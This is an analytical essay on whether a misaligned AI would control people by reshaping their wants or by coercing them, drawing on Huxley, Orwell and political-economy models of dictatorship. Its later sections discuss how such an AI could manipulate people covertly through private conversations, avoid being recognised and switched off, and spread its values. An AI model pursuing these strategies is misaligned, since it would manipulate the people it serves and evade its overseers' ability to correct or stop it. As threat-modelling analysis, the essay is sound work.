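# Why a misaligned AI might prefer contented compliance to coercion

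## The claim, its terms and the two novels

A misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. People would presumably resist such a system if they could. It could overpower them and keep watch over them so that they comply because they must, or it could change what they want until they no longer object. Some people expect changing wants to work better for the AI, because force has to go on for as long as people want something else, while a person who has come to want what the AI needs requires no guard. Saying that the AI "prefers" a method means only that the method serves its goals better, so the claim does not depend on whether the system feels or wishes anything.

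The idea is older than AI, and most readers have met it in fiction. In *Brave New World*, Huxley (1932) imagined a world state whose subjects love their servitude. Seventeen years later, in *Nineteen eighty-four*, Orwell imagined a state that rules by fear. Huxley then wrote to Orwell that rulers would eventually adopt the kind of rule he had described in his own novel, because it was more efficient. The letter contains most of the argument in brief, but Huxley uses several terms loosely, and they need to be distinguished.

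### Four ways to get a boy home by ten

Take a mother who wants her sixteen-year-old son home by ten on school nights. The boy would rather stay out.

She can confiscate his phone whenever he comes in late, and track where he is so that he knows she will find out. This is **coercion**, which means getting compliance by force, or by threatening and imposing penalties, including the surveillance that makes the threats credible. She can give him five pounds for every night he is home on time. This is **payment**, which gives him something he already wants without changing what he wants. She can point out that he has a maths exam on Friday. If that brings him home, she has used **persuasion**, which changes beliefs or choices by argument, framing or appeal, though he may still want to be out just as much as before. Or she can get him into rowing, with a crew that meets at six in the morning,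 and encourage it until late nights bore him by spring. This is **preference-shaping**, which means changing what someone wants so that he willingly does what the shaper needs.

The difference would show if the mother went away for a fortnight. The boy who feared for his phone and the boy who came home for the money would both stay out until one. The boy with the exam would come home until Friday. The rower would be in bed by ten with nobody watching, and would be puzzled if a friend offered to free him. Successful preference-shaping produces his condition, **contented compliance**, in which a person complies, is satisfied and has no wish to resist.

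There is no sharp line between persuasion and preference-shaping, since years of argument can change what a person cares about. The distinction still matters when interpreting evidence. A chatbot that changes someone's opinion of a tax has persuaded them, but this does not show that it has changed what they want from life. Preference-shaping is not wrong in itself. Parents and teachers do it routinely, mostly for the child's good. A misaligned AI would do it to serve goals that the people it influenced would have rejected beforehand.

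The same household illustrates three more terms. The **upkeep cost** is what the controller has to spend each year to keep people complying, such as the mother's evenings of checking or her five-pound notes. **Relapse** is the return of old wants, or the arrival of new unwelcome ones, once the shaping weakens. The boy might quit the crew and go back to his old friends, or stay in it and take up late parties with the other rowers. **Preference falsification** means publicly claiming a want or loyalty one does not have, usually from fear. A boy who is afraid of losing his phone might say he loves quiet evenings at home, and he would look exactly like the rower until his mother left.

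### The argument in five premises

With those terms in hand, the case for expecting preference-shaping from a misaligned AI comes to this:

1. Coercion leaves opposing wants in place.
2. Those wants cause the AI recurring cost and risk.
3. The AI can change people's wants at an acceptable price.
4. Changed wants last.
5. The AI's goals require living people whose compliance matters.

Anyone who accepts all five has good reason to think that shaping is a better strategy than coercion, because it replaces unending effort with a large effort at the start. But any one of the five can be false even if the others are true.

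Premise 1 sounds almost true by definition, since a threat changes what a person does, not what he wants to do. Yet people do sometimes grow fond of what they began under threat, and a boy who has to come home may discover that he likes sleep. How much premise 2 matters depends on what discontented people can do. If nobody dares to test a threat, maintaining it may take rather little effort. Premises 3 and 4 are factual claims about human beings. They also hide a second kind of upkeep, because wants that drift back need shaping again, and a shaper who has to repeat the work every year has lost much of the method's advantage.

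Only premise 5 has no counterpart in human politics. Every human ruler has needed subjects to farm and fight, but an AI might not need people. If it had a **decisive advantage**, meaning enough power to get its way whatever people do, their contentment would make no difference to it. An AI with no use for living people would also have no reason to consider what they want. The argument therefore applies to an AI that is strong enough to shape people but still depends on them in some way.

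Even if all the premises hold, the argument has two gaps. First, it leaves out payment, which may take fewer resources than shaping or coercion for an AI that can produce what people already want. Second, it assumes a system that weighs its options and picks one, but a system might come to shape people without weighing anything. An **influence incentive** is a feature of a system's reward that lets the system score higher by changing the person, and training under such a reward could lead a system to shape people without any strategy.

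### How the two states keep control

In *Brave New World*, set in the year 632 After Ford, the World State begins controlling its citizens before birth. It grows them in bottles, in five castes from Alpha down to Epsilon. Technicians give the lower castes less oxygen, which stunts the brain. They pass the embryos of future tropical workers through alternating hot and cool tunnels, with hard X-rays in the cool ones, so that the embryos leave the bottle with a horror of cold. The Director of the hatchery tells his students that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

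Conditioning continues in the nursery. Nurses set eight-month-old Delta babies down in front of roses and picture books, wait until they are happily absorbed, and then set off sirens and run an electric current through the floor. After two hundred of these lessons, the Deltas will hate books and flowers for life. The state teaches subtler attitudes during sleep. While Beta children sleep, loudspeakers under their pillows quietly repeat that they are glad to be Betas. The children hear this 120 times a night, three nights a week, for thirty months, or about 47,000 times in all. Adults get easy sex, constant entertainment and soma, a drug that relieves any bad mood.

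Huxley also gave this state a history, which illustrates premises 1 and 2. Its rulers try coercion first. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, tells the students that the government once compelled everyone to consume a yearly quota of goods. Huge numbers of people refused and went back to nature and books. The government machine-gunned eight hundred of them at Golders Green and gassed two thousand more at the British Museum. In the end, Mond says, the Controllers "realized that force was no good" and turned to slower but far surer methods.

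Readers less often remember an episode in which the shaping itself goes wrong. An earlier generation of conditioners had taught the lower castes to love flowers and wild nature so that they would pay to travel to the countryside. They did, but they bought nothing there because enjoying the landscape was free. The state then trained the next children to hate the country but love country sports, which need expensive equipment. The earlier conditioners had produced the desire they intended but not all the behaviour they needed. Errors of this kind should count among the drawbacks covered by premise 3.

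Orwell's Oceania controls its citizens from outside. Winston Smith, a minor official of the ruling Party, lives in front of a telescreen that transmits as well as receives. He can turn it down but not off, and since he never knows when the Thought Police are watching, he behaves as if they always are. The Party trains children to denounce their parents. The kindly shopkeeper who rents Winston a room for his love affair turns out to be a policeman. Those who are caught go to the Ministry of Love, where interrogators beat them, torture them with electricity and finally confront each one with whatever he fears most. Party members respond by habitually falsifying their preferences. Winston arranges his face before he turns towards the screen, and he shouts with everyone else at the daily Two Minutes Hate.

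### Huxley's letter, and what he thought nine years later

Huxley taught French at Eton in 1917, and Orwell was one of his pupils. In a letter of 21 October 1949, which Letters of Note's *1984 v a brave new world* reprints in full, Huxley thanked Orwell for a copy of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, praised it, and then disagreed with it. He doubted that "the policy of the boot-on-the-face" could go on indefinitely. He expected rulers to find "less arduous and wasteful" ways to govern, namely infant conditioning and hypnosis aided by barbiturates. He thought they would discover these methods within a generation, and that a felt need for efficiency would drive the change.

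No government came to rule by barbiturates within the generation Huxley predicted. His forecast of the method matters less than a step in his reasoning that is easy to miss. He claimed that shaping people is more efficient than clubs and prisons, and also that it satisfies the lust for power just as completely. Orwell had already written a reply to the second claim. O'Brien, the Party official who interrogates Winston, explains that obedience is not enough, because unless a man is suffering, nobody can be sure that he obeys the Party's will and not his own. O'Brien sees cruelty as the purpose of power rather than a means of keeping it, so a more efficient method that avoided cruelty would not appeal to him.

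Huxley's efficiency argument therefore covers only rulers who want nothing beyond compliance. He seems to have noticed this. In *Brave New World Revisited*, a book of essays on how his forecasts were faring, Huxley (1958) observed that Oceania's rulers want to exercise power for its own sake, while his own Controllers aim first to keep their subjects from making trouble. A misaligned AI that needed people's work, or only needed them not to interfere, would be more like the Controllers. But the efficiency argument doesn't show that an AI would have either need, so assuming one is a guess about its goals.

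The 1958 book also states premises 1 and 2 most plainly. Huxley wrote that punishment temporarily stops unwelcome behaviour but does not permanently reduce the tendency towards it, and that its psychological by-products may be as bad as the behaviour. He based this on then-recent research on animals and people, and concluded that government by terror works less well in the long run than government by reward and manipulation.

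Huxley, however, did not distinguish reward from manipulation. His main example was the Soviet Union after Stalin, where engineers and scientists had good salaries, low taxes and some professional freedom, while the state still controlled the people at the bottom mostly by punishment. The engineers and scientists were getting what they already wanted. In the terms above, that is payment, and it does not show that anyone's wants had changed.

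Huxley had grown more cautious in some respects about the power of preference-shaping. He ruled out genetic standardisation, the foundation of the World State, for a long time to come, so rulers would have to work on people who were born different and stayed different. He cited an estimate by writers on hypnosis that about a fifth of people are very easy to hypnotise, while another fifth cannot be hypnotised unless drugs or fatigue have worn them down. He therefore expected future rulers to back up their manipulation with economic coercion and threats of violence. This is a good deal weaker than the claim in the letter, because shaping is now only the main instrument of rule, with force held in reserve for the people it does not reach.

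Within a few pages, the book suggests both that changed wants last (premise 4) and that they do not. Huxley compared contented subjects to dodos, birds that gave up flight because food was plentiful on the ground, and predicted that the subjects would clamour for their wings as soon as their rations fell. Soon afterwards he wrote that there seemed to be "no good reason why a thoroughly scientific dictatorship should ever be overthrown". The passages are compatible if scientific dictators never let the rations fall, but then the contentment depends on the rations, and the dictator still has to keep supplying them indefinitely.

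### Why the contrast is less clean than usual

People usually present the two novels as opposites. Open Culture's *Aldous Huxley to George Orwell* is typical. In its summary, Huxley's elite amuse the masses into submission with soma and casual sex, while Orwell's Oceania keeps them in check with endless war and a hyper-competent surveillance state. This leaves out part of Huxley's account and is wrong about the masses in Orwell's.

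Huxley's World State has riot police. When John, an outsider raised on a reservation in New Mexico, throws a hospital staff's soma ration out of the window, the Deltas who were queuing for it riot. The police arrive in gas masks, pump soma vapour into the hall, play a recorded speech about peace and happiness, and squirt anaesthetic at the fiercest fighters. The state uses force here, though very gently, after the supply has failed for only a few minutes. Huxley wrote in 1958 that grounded dodos would clamour for their wings when their rations were reduced, and his 1932 novel had already shown a cut in rations causing unrest.

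The state also has dissenters, who come from the caste it treats best. Bernard Marx is a specialist in sleep-teaching who can recite the number of repetitions behind each popular belief and scorns the people who believe it. His friend Helmholtz Watson writes slogans for the state and wants to write something better. Mond exiles both of them to islands, and says that without the islands he supposes he would have to put such people in the lethal chamber. Mond once had to choose between exile and a career as a Controller, and he keeps forbidden books in a safe. The people who run the system have to understand it, and this appears to be why it controls them less firmly.

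In Oceania, the Party uses telescreens mainly to watch its own members. The proles, the working class, make up about 85 per cent of the population, and most of them have no telescreen at home. A department of the Ministry of Truth supplies them with sensational newspapers, cheap novels, films full of sex and songs composed by machine. They also have beer, football and a lottery. A few agents of the Thought Police move among them and eliminate anyone who might become dangerous, but the Party cares little about what the proles believe. Most of this is closer to rewarding people with cheap goods than to preference-shaping, because the Party satisfies tastes it didn't need to create. Still, this is how the Party governs most of the population, and it relies far less on force than Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face suggests.

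The Party wants more than compliance from Winston. O'Brien tells him that past inquisitors made a mistake by killing unrepentant heretics, because this turned them into martyrs. The Party converts the heretic before killing him: "we capture his inner mind, we reshape him." By the last page Winston loves Big Brother, and there is no sign that he is pretending.

The Party uses torture to shape Winston's preferences until he loves Big Brother, and the Delta babies learn to hate roses from electric shocks. Both methods use pain to change what someone wants, so whether a method counts as coercion or as shaping depends on the person's state afterwards, when nobody is threatening him any more, and not on how gentle the method is. Converting Winston also takes far more work than conditioning the babies. The nurses condition a whole batch at once with a siren and an electrified floor. O'Brien says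 that he has watched over Winston for seven years, and the Party gets one convert, whom it intends to shoot, so an organisation that cared about efficiency would not convert people in that way.

### What a novel can and cannot establish

The novels show that contented compliance is a coherent idea. Huxley described a society in which people do what their rulers need, enjoy it and would refuse rescue, in enough detail for a reader to see how its parts would fit together and where they might fail. This is useful because readers might otherwise suspect that willing servitude is a contradiction.

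The two novels don't show how many resources either kind of rule requires or how likely it is, because Huxley and Orwell invented the conditions. Two hundred shocks give the Deltas a lifelong hatred of books, which none of them outgrows, because Huxley wrote it that way. Orwell never had to say how many people it takes to watch the telescreens, or who watches those people. Each writer made his regime as stable as his story required, so neither novel is evidence against the other. Huxley's 1949 letter is limited in the same way, because it was a well-read man's forecast, made without measurements of the resources either kind of rule requires.

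In August 2023, Park, Goldstein and colleagues made an early attempt to apply the contrast to AI in *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that had learned to mislead people. They argued that power over humans would help an autonomous AI with almost any goal, since it would help the system preserve itself and obtain resources. They distinguished soft power from hard power. Soft power influences people through "appeal, prestige, and positive persuasion", and their examples are AI girlfriends and boyfriends, AI-led religions and AI-led media campaigns. Hard power works through "coercion and negative persuasion", which covers violence, threats of violence and threats of economic coercion. They added that deception helps with both.

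The distinction takes up one paragraph of a long paper, and Park and colleagues did not say which method an AI would favour or what resources either would require. Hard power corresponds closely to coercion as defined above. Soft power is broader and includes persuasion as well as preference-shaping. An artificial companion might talk a lonely man into one purchase without changing what he wants, or it might over some years become the thing he most wants, and the paper's definition does not separate the two. Park and colleagues described something like contented compliance under the social side effects of AI, not under takeover. They warned that systems which habitually tell users what they like to hear may create "dulled, compliant human users", whether or not any system is seeking power over them.

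## Models of what force and persuasion cost a ruler

Huxley thought conditioning more efficient than clubs and prisons, but he never quantified the efficiency of either. A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates the conditions under which he would be right.

### How long shaping takes to pay for itself

Suppose that changing one person's wants costs F once, and that keeping the new wants in place costs another u each year. Coercing the same person costs c each year, for as long as he goes on wanting something else. After T years, a ruler who shapes him has spent F + uT, and a ruler who coerces him has spent cT. The totals are equal when

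T = F / (c − u)

and from then on shaping is the cheaper method. If F is 100, u is 2 and c is 12, shaping catches up after ten years.

If automated surveillance cuts c from 12 to 4, a shaped person still costs less each year than a coerced one, but the saving shrinks from 10 to 2, so shaping takes fifty years to break even. If c falls to 2, it never does. Cheap surveillance therefore weakens premise 2, the claim that opposing wants are a recurring expense. But whatever lowers the cost of surveillance may also lower the cost of influence. If F fell from 100 to 20 with c at 4, shaping would again break even in ten years.

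Premise 4, that changed wants last, affects u, the yearly upkeep for each shaped person. Suppose that one shaped person in twenty relapses each year and needs the whole treatment again. Average upkeep then rises from 2 to 7, and with c at 12, shaping takes twenty years to catch up with coercion. If one in ten relapses, upkeep reaches 12 and shaping never catches up.

People also die, and their children are born with wants the ruler hasn't shaped. If newcomers replace 2 per cent of the population each year and each costs 100 to condition, annual upkeep rises by 2 per person. This matters little to a ruler for whom coercion would cost 12 a year, but it eliminates the advantage of shaping for a ruler who could coerce people for 4. The estimate may overstate the added upkeep, since contented parents might pass on their wants at no cost to the ruler.

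The yearly cost of coercion should also include the risk of revolt. If a revolt would cost the ruler 500 per person ruled and has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, that risk adds 5 to c. With cheap surveillance, coercion then costs 9 a year instead of 4, and the total cost of shaping matches that of coercion after about fourteen years instead of fifty. So when surveillance is cheap, the case for shaping depends mostly on how likely coerced people are to revolt, and on whether shaped people are any less likely to.

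Patience matters too. A ruler who needs people for only five more years should coerce them under every set of numbers above.

### The guards have to be willing

A ruler needs other people to carry out coercion. In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume asked why the many submit so easily to the few when the many are always stronger. He answered that "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he had to lead the mamluks, the soldiers who coerced those subjects for him, by their opinions.

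Hume granted that fear and the hope of reward strengthen a government, but he thought that neither could found one. A tyrant alone has only one man's strength, so nobody would have reason to fear him unless other people already obeyed him for some reason besides fear. Nor would the public look to him for favours if he had no authority to grant them. Hume thought people must first believe that the government is useful to them, has a right to its power, or respects their right to property.

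A ruler who relies on coercion therefore has to keep his guards loyal as well as pay their wages. In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Guriev and Treisman (2015) described an autocrat's greatest nightmare as ordering his security services to crush the opposition and seeing them split or disobey. They expected this danger to grow as the services become better educated and more professional. If Hume was right, every regime that rules most people by fear has to rule a smaller group by other means. Shaping the guards could be worthwhile even where shaping everyone else would take too many resources.

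Automated enforcement would change this. An AI would not need to persuade machines that obey it, and by controlling many of them it could exert more force than one person can. The superior numbers of the governed would then matter much less.

Machines still need electricity, spare parts and repair. As long as people supply these, they can refuse, as the mamluks could. Hume's argument would stop applying entirely only if the AI could do without those people too. By then it would be close to a decisive advantage, where premise 5 fails and the comparison between shaping and coercion stops mattering. His argument is strongest before then, when machines can do a guard's work but people still run the power stations.

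### Why a frightened society can look stable

The revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised both the governments that fell and the people who brought them down. Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, attributed the surprise to preference falsification. East Europeans hid their dislike of communist rule and so misled one another about the chances of an uprising. This gave governments that most people privately despised what he called "an aura of invincibility".

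Kuran gave each person a threshold, which is the amount of open opposition he needs to see before he joins it. The threshold is lower for someone who hates the regime and higher for someone who fears punishment. Take his example of ten people, with thresholds counted in persons:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

The first person in a group of ten protests regardless of what the others do. The second and third would each join if they saw two protesters, but they see only one, so they stay home, and so does everyone else. An observer would report that the protester is an eccentric and the other nine are loyal.

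Then the second person has a bad day at a government office, and her threshold drops from 2 to 1. One protester is now enough to bring her out. That makes two, which is enough for the third person, and three are enough for the fourth. The protest keeps growing until nine people are in the street. Only the tenth, who supports the government no matter what, stays home. Eight people have joined the protest, although only the second dislikes the government more than before.

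The outcome also depends on people's exact thresholds. If the third person's threshold had been 3 instead of 2, the same bad day would have produced only two protesters. Because people conceal their thresholds, neither the police nor the opposition could have told the two societies apart beforehand.

Fear and preference-shaping both keep people at home, but they respond differently to bad news for the ruler. If a rumour spreads through the quiet society described earlier that the police won't shoot, everyone who was afraid needs one fewer companion to join a protest. The middle eight thresholds each drop by one, and nine people end up in the street. But if the ruler had already changed what the fourth and fifth people want, so that no number of protesters would make them wish to join, the same rumour would bring out only the first three people, because the next person needs to see four.

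This is the best theoretical support for the claim that shaping is more stable. It also suggests that a ruler needn't reach everybody, so the cost F might apply to only part of the population. But the ruler has to reach the right people. If the ruler had converted only the fourth person, the fifth would still have joined once three people were protesting, and the protest would have grown to eight.

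Frightening people makes this targeting harder for a ruler. The political economist Ronald Wintrobe called the problem the dictator's dilemma. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which examines how far the dilemma is real, summarises it as the claim that repression leaves an autocrat less secure because it deprives him of information about discontent. The journal version (2025) points out that under heavy repression the opposition can't tell how popular he is either.

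A ruler who combines shaping with threats has the same difficulty telling whether the shaping has worked, because converts and frightened liars behave alike until he withdraws the threat. The threshold argument assumes premise 4. If the conditioning wore off slowly, and each lapsed convert kept quiet because he thought he was the only one, the society would be as ready to tip as Kuran's.

### The dictator who only has to seem competent

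Most formal work on dictators concerns control over what people know, which is cheaper than conditioning. Guriev and Treisman set out to explain how rulers such as Alberto Fujimori in Peru held on to power while using little violence. In their model, the dictator is either competent or incompetent. He and a small elite know which, but the general public does not, and the elite can't remove him without the public's help. Everyone would rather have a competent ruler, because the economy does well more often under one.

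The public judges the ruler's competence by three signals: its own standard of living, state propaganda, and whatever messages from the elite get past the censor. A competent dictator produces convincing propaganda for free, and the elite has nothing bad to report about him. So if the propaganda fails to convince, or a single critical message gets through, the public concludes that the ruler is incompetent and overthrows him.

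An incompetent dictator can try to pass for a competent one who has had bad luck by spending money on better propaganda, on censorship, or on buying the elite's silence. But the money comes out of the public's standard of living, which the public sees. This works only when the economy has done well. He then keeps living standards at the level of a bad year and spends the difference on managing what people hear.

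Suppose that fully convincing propaganda and complete censorship would each cost 1, and that a ruler has 0.6 to spend in a good year. If he splits it evenly, his propaganda and his censorship each succeed with probability 0.3. He needs both to succeed, so he survives with probability 0.09.

The dictator could bribe the elite instead of censoring them, but better propaganda raises the bribe he must offer. Each member weighs the bribe against the chance that speaking out would bring the dictator down. That chance rises as propaganda improves, because a ruler whose propaganda fails will fall even if everyone stays silent. In one case that Guriev and Treisman plot, the elite's potential gain from a new ruler is two and a half times the cost of complete propaganda. The dictator would then spend about 0.43 on the elite and 0.17 on propaganda, and would survive with probability 0.17, nearly double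 his chance with censorship. Whenever both methods are possible in the model, bribery gives him better odds, though Guriev and Treisman warn that this may depend on the simple cost functions they chose.

These are poor odds, but a ruler who survives may become safer. If incompetent rulers seldom survive, the public takes survival as a sign of competence, so his reputation improves with each year in office.

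The dictator can also pay for police, which make it harder for citizens to revolt. Guriev and Treisman found that he does this only as a last resort. While propaganda and bribes can keep him in office, spending on police lowers his chances of staying there, because the money would have helped him more elsewhere. He turns to the police when good and bad years differ so much that people stop believing his excuses. Even then, he spends only enough on repression that he can afford to bribe the elite again.

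This looks like a mathematical version of Huxley's efficiency argument. But it assumes, as Guriev and Treisman state, that repression is so expensive that the dictator can never afford enough of it to remove every incentive to revolt. If he could, they write, he would always do so and would never use the other instruments. Cheap automated enforcement might let an AI afford that much repression.

Guriev and Treisman (2018), in *Informational Autocrats*, similarly judged that repression remains more cost-effective than manipulation in poor countries. In highly developed countries, they thought, the informed elite is usually too large for manipulation to work. Ruling by manipulating information suits the countries in between.

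Their dictator also never changes what anyone wants. The public wants a competent ruler throughout, and he gives it a false belief about whether it has one, which this discussion counts as persuasion. Guriev and Treisman draw the same distinction between Hitler and Stalin, who tried to reshape citizens' goals and values, and the newer autocrats, who try only to look competent. *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman 2020), the published form of the model, accordingly distinguishes its dictators from those who survive by force or ideology. The model can show that deceiving people may cost less than frightening them, but it doesn't address what changing their wants would cost. Deception is also more fragile than successful preference-shaping would be, because one true message ends the dictator's rule, whereas people who had come to want what he wanted might be unmoved by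 the same message.

### Why a harsher ruler may also lie more

Gitmez and Sonin (2023), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, argued that force and persuasion each make the other more useful, whereas in the models above they compete for the same money. In their model, the ruler may be good or bad for the citizens, who start with different opinions about which he is. He first chooses how harshly to punish opponents. He then appoints editors and passes censorship laws, which determine how often the media will praise him if he is bad. Citizens know this policy and discount the praise accordingly.

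Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the ruler is good, and will support him if she becomes at least 50 per cent sure. Honest media, which praise him only when he is good, would win her support 30 per cent of the time. If the media also praise him about 43 per cent of the time when he is bad, she hears praise 60 per cent of the time. Half of that praise is true, which is just enough to win her support. If the media lied any more often, praise would no longer make her sure enough to support him.

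Now suppose the ruler increases the punishment for opposing him, so that 40 per cent confidence is enough for her to support him. The media can then praise him in 64 per cent of the bad cases, and she will support him 75 per cent of the time. Because of the threat, she requires less evidence, so the ruler lies more. In the full model, with many citizens, Gitmez and Sonin proved that when repression becomes cheaper, the ruler uses more of both repression and propaganda.

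They found the same pattern when the ruler removes sceptics in advance. Those who remain think better of him on average, so he can feed them more propaganda. Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin (2025), in *Propaganda and Repression in Diverse Societies*, added that propaganda works less well where people's views are diverse, so a regime there relies more on repression and can benefit from making those views less diverse. A regime could do that by purging people, but shaping their preferences would have the same effect and leave them alive and working.

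The conflict with Guriev and Treisman arises largely because their dictator pays for everything from one budget, so spending on police leaves less for propaganda. In Gitmez and Sonin's model, the ruler loses only credibility by lying. An AI that could write a million personal messages for next to nothing would be more like Gitmez and Sonin's ruler, and cheap enforcement would then give it a reason to persuade more. But their model too rules out complete repression, by assuming that the cost of each further increase rises without limit as the ruler approaches it. If repression were complete, citizens would support him whatever they believed, and propaganda would be pointless.

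In Gitmez and Sonin's model, a citizen supports the ruler if her confidence in him is at least p − q, where p measures how averse she is to supporting him and q is the punishment for opposing him. Shaping her preferences to reduce p by 0.1 therefore has the same effect on her choice as increasing q by 0.1. A ruler who cares just about behaviour has a reason to prefer contented citizens to frightened ones only if they take fewer resources to control. He has to keep spending resources on punishment for as long as he rules, while a lower p might last without further spending. Whether it would last is the question in premise 4, which Gitmez and Sonin did not address because they treated p as fixed.

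### Obedience from people with much to lose

Another alternative to shaping what people want leaves their wants alone and still needs little violence. In *A Dynamic Model of Authoritarian Social Control*, Lagunoff (2024) models a ruler who wants conformity for its own sake, for example in religion or art. Each citizen has her own ideal way of behaving, which never changes. The ruler gets only an imperfect signal of what she does. Based on that signal, he can reward her, confiscate some or all of her wealth, or go further and imprison her.

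Lagunoff found that a ruler with such powers does not use them to the full, for reasons unrelated to the direct expense of punishing people. The first reason is overcompliance. A citizen who fears terrible punishment if the signal goes against her will play safe by becoming more extreme than the ruler wanted. The early conditioners in *Brave New World* made a similar mistake by using a strong method that produced behaviour they had no use for.

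The second reason is that confiscation uses up the ruler's leverage. Once a citizen has lost her house and savings, the ruler can no longer threaten to take them. A patient ruler therefore punishes lightly and lets citizens grow rich, and past a certain level of wealth they conform completely. Lagunoff called this the Singapore effect. An impatient ruler, or one unable to hand out rewards, ends up with a few prosperous, compliant citizens and a mass of poor people who have stopped complying.

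The patient ruler's subjects obey because of what they could lose, and if the threat disappeared, each would go back to doing as she liked. From outside, their society would still look much like contented compliance, since people are comfortable and obedient and hardly anyone goes to prison. An AI might find this arrangement good enough. It would still need a credible threat, but it would not need a technique for changing what people want, which is the least certain part of the case for shaping.

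### Przeworski's complaint

Przeworski (2022), in *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, objected to much of this literature, partly because the models "just do not 'feel right'" to someone who has lived under such regimes. He criticised what the models leave out and the psychology they assume, but did not object to formal modelling itself.

Przeworski thought the most important omission is performance. In the standard model, a ruler facing bad conditions hides them, explains them away or calls the police, but never improves them. Real autocrats also collect the rubbish and build roads. Peasants from around Chongqing who have moved into decent city flats, and whose incomes have doubled every five years, don't need propaganda to know they are better off. Przeworski knew of no evidence that manipulating information had ever saved an autocrat who would otherwise have fallen. If he is right,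 the models overrate force and persuasion relative to giving people what they already want.

Przeworski also doubted that people have the clear-cut beliefs the models depend on. He told a Polish joke about Comrade Kowalski, who sits silent through a party meeting on the dangers of American imperialism. When asked whether he has an opinion, Kowalski says that he does, but he doesn't know whether he agrees with it. Kuran would say that Kowalski's private preference differs from his public one. Przeworski thought the truth could be less clear. Fear can become a habit, and a person who acts from habit no longer notices the fear and doesn't feel less free because of it. If that happens often, premise 1 is doubtful, because prolonged coercion would shape preferences to some extent without anyone planning it.

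Przeworski also had a reservation about thresholds. He wrote that most people in communist Poland opposed the regime, but nobody thought it could fall, because the Soviet army would not allow it. The number of opponents began to matter only when it became clear that the Soviets could not or would not intervene. Kuran's mechanism therefore works only against a regime that protest could bring down. By the counts Przeworski cites, mass protest causes only about one in eight authoritarian breakdowns. If most rulers fall to their own insiders, shaping the whole population protects them from the less common danger.

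Some of this criticism applies to any attempt to measure contented compliance. Przeworski argued that when people can't object, observers can't tell from the absence of protest whether people are satisfied or afraid. He also doubted surveys, because neither outsiders nor rulers know which beliefs people reveal when they say they support the Chinese Communist Party. The absence of protest is therefore poor evidence that preference-shaping has worked, though his objections don't show that it fails.

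### Tactics between the boot and the nursery

The models concentrate on a few of the instruments that governments use. *Political Control* (Hassan, Mattingly and Nugent, 2022) reviews research on the tactics leaders use to secure compliance and minimise resistance. It sorts the tactics by whether they are violent, and by whether they work through material things, such as money and bodily safety, or immaterial ones, such as emotions, worldviews and a sense of belonging.

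Repression is violent and material, and is the plainest form of coercion. Violence can also work through feelings, which Hassan and colleagues call repression by extension. In Tunisia under President Ben Ali, for example, the state arrested the brothers of activists in hiding to make the activists come out. Coercive distribution is non-violent and material. The state provides welfare benefits and uses them to win or compel obedience, combining payment with a threat, much like the leverage that Lagunoff's patient ruler builds up. Hassan and colleagues class indoctrination, for example through schools, and infiltration as non-violent and immaterial. In infiltration, the state enters organisations and uses their members to put social pressure on others.

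Of these methods, indoctrination is the closest to preference-shaping. Infiltration may make a man comply because he fears what his neighbours will think, without changing what he wants. A ruler who finds the drawbacks of open violence too great therefore has several other options before he tries to change what people want. The two-way comparison at the start of this section leaves those options out, which makes preference-shaping look better than it should.

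The review also complicates both costs, c and u. Repression can work without being constant or extensive. When a weak state represses unpredictably, the arbitrariness can undermine organised resistance, so c may be low even without good surveillance. But Hassan and colleagues also report that society often resists whatever tactic the state uses, including non-violent ones, so a realistic u would have to include resentment at the shaping itself.

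They note that the targets of violence know someone is trying to control them, while the targets of non-violent control sometimes don't. The cost figures don't include this difference.

### Where an AI would differ from these rulers

Several of the assumptions that make force unattractive in these models are facts about human rulers. A human ruler needs guards, and complete repression takes more resources than he can spare. An AI with enough machines might be free of both limits, and then Hume's argument and the informational theory of autocracy would no longer be reasons to avoid coercion. An AI that people could not remove would resemble the Polish regime when everyone still believed the Soviet army would protect it, in that discontent would be widespread but would hardly threaten it.

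Gitmez and Sonin considered a ruler who sends each citizen a different message. He would achieve the most persuasion possible if he knew everyone's attitude and could keep citizens from seeing one another's messages or any other source. Gitmez and Sonin argued that real dictators can't do this because sceptics hide their views for fear of punishment. A ruler who has to let citizens choose their own news source does no better than one who broadcasts the same message to everyone. An AI that talked privately with millions of people might learn their attitudes from the conversations and would not have to rely on them to choose the right source, but it would still have to stop them from comparing what it told them.

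The models also assume that the ruler benefits from the public's support or conformity. They don't cover an AI that could satisfy people's existing wants with little effort, or get rid of the people.

In all of these models, the citizens know that they have a ruler and whom to overthrow, even if they misjudge how good he is. A misaligned AI might not be recognized as a ruler early on, when people could still switch it off and thought it was a useful product. Surveillance and threats would make people realize what it was. If it changed what they wanted instead, they might never find out, and for a weak AI, staying undetected could matter more than any difference between c and u.

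## When a misaligned AI would gain by changing what people want

The rulers in those models already hold power and only have to keep it. A misaligned AI would probably begin as a product that its makers could retrain, replace or switch off. It might try to seize control, hide its goals until it was stronger, pay people for what it needed, or carry on with its assigned work. It would gain by changing what people want only if that served its goals better than any of these options.

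### Spreading values instead of waiting

Grace (2024), in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, argued that a misaligned AI more powerful than one person but not powerful enough to take over the world would usually do better by promoting its values straight away than by behaving well until it could take over. She thought this range of power was quite broad, and doubted that waiting, the strategy people commonly worry about, would be the best plan for most systems.

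Her example is an AI that wants things to have red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag with that pattern and attach it to a cause likely to catch on. It could coin a slang word for things that happen near red stripes. If it talked to billions of people a day, it could take its values for granted in conversation, or imply that elites held them. The world would end up with more red stripes, and people would still be running it.

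The argument depends on partial success being worth something. Grace thought that taking over 1 per cent of the world might be worth about 1 per cent of the future in expectation, though people often reason as if controlling everything were different in kind from controlling a little. A minority set of values may well die out eventually. But if one set of values is going to end up with everything, it could be the AI's, and she was unsure whether the chance of that is above or below 1 per cent.

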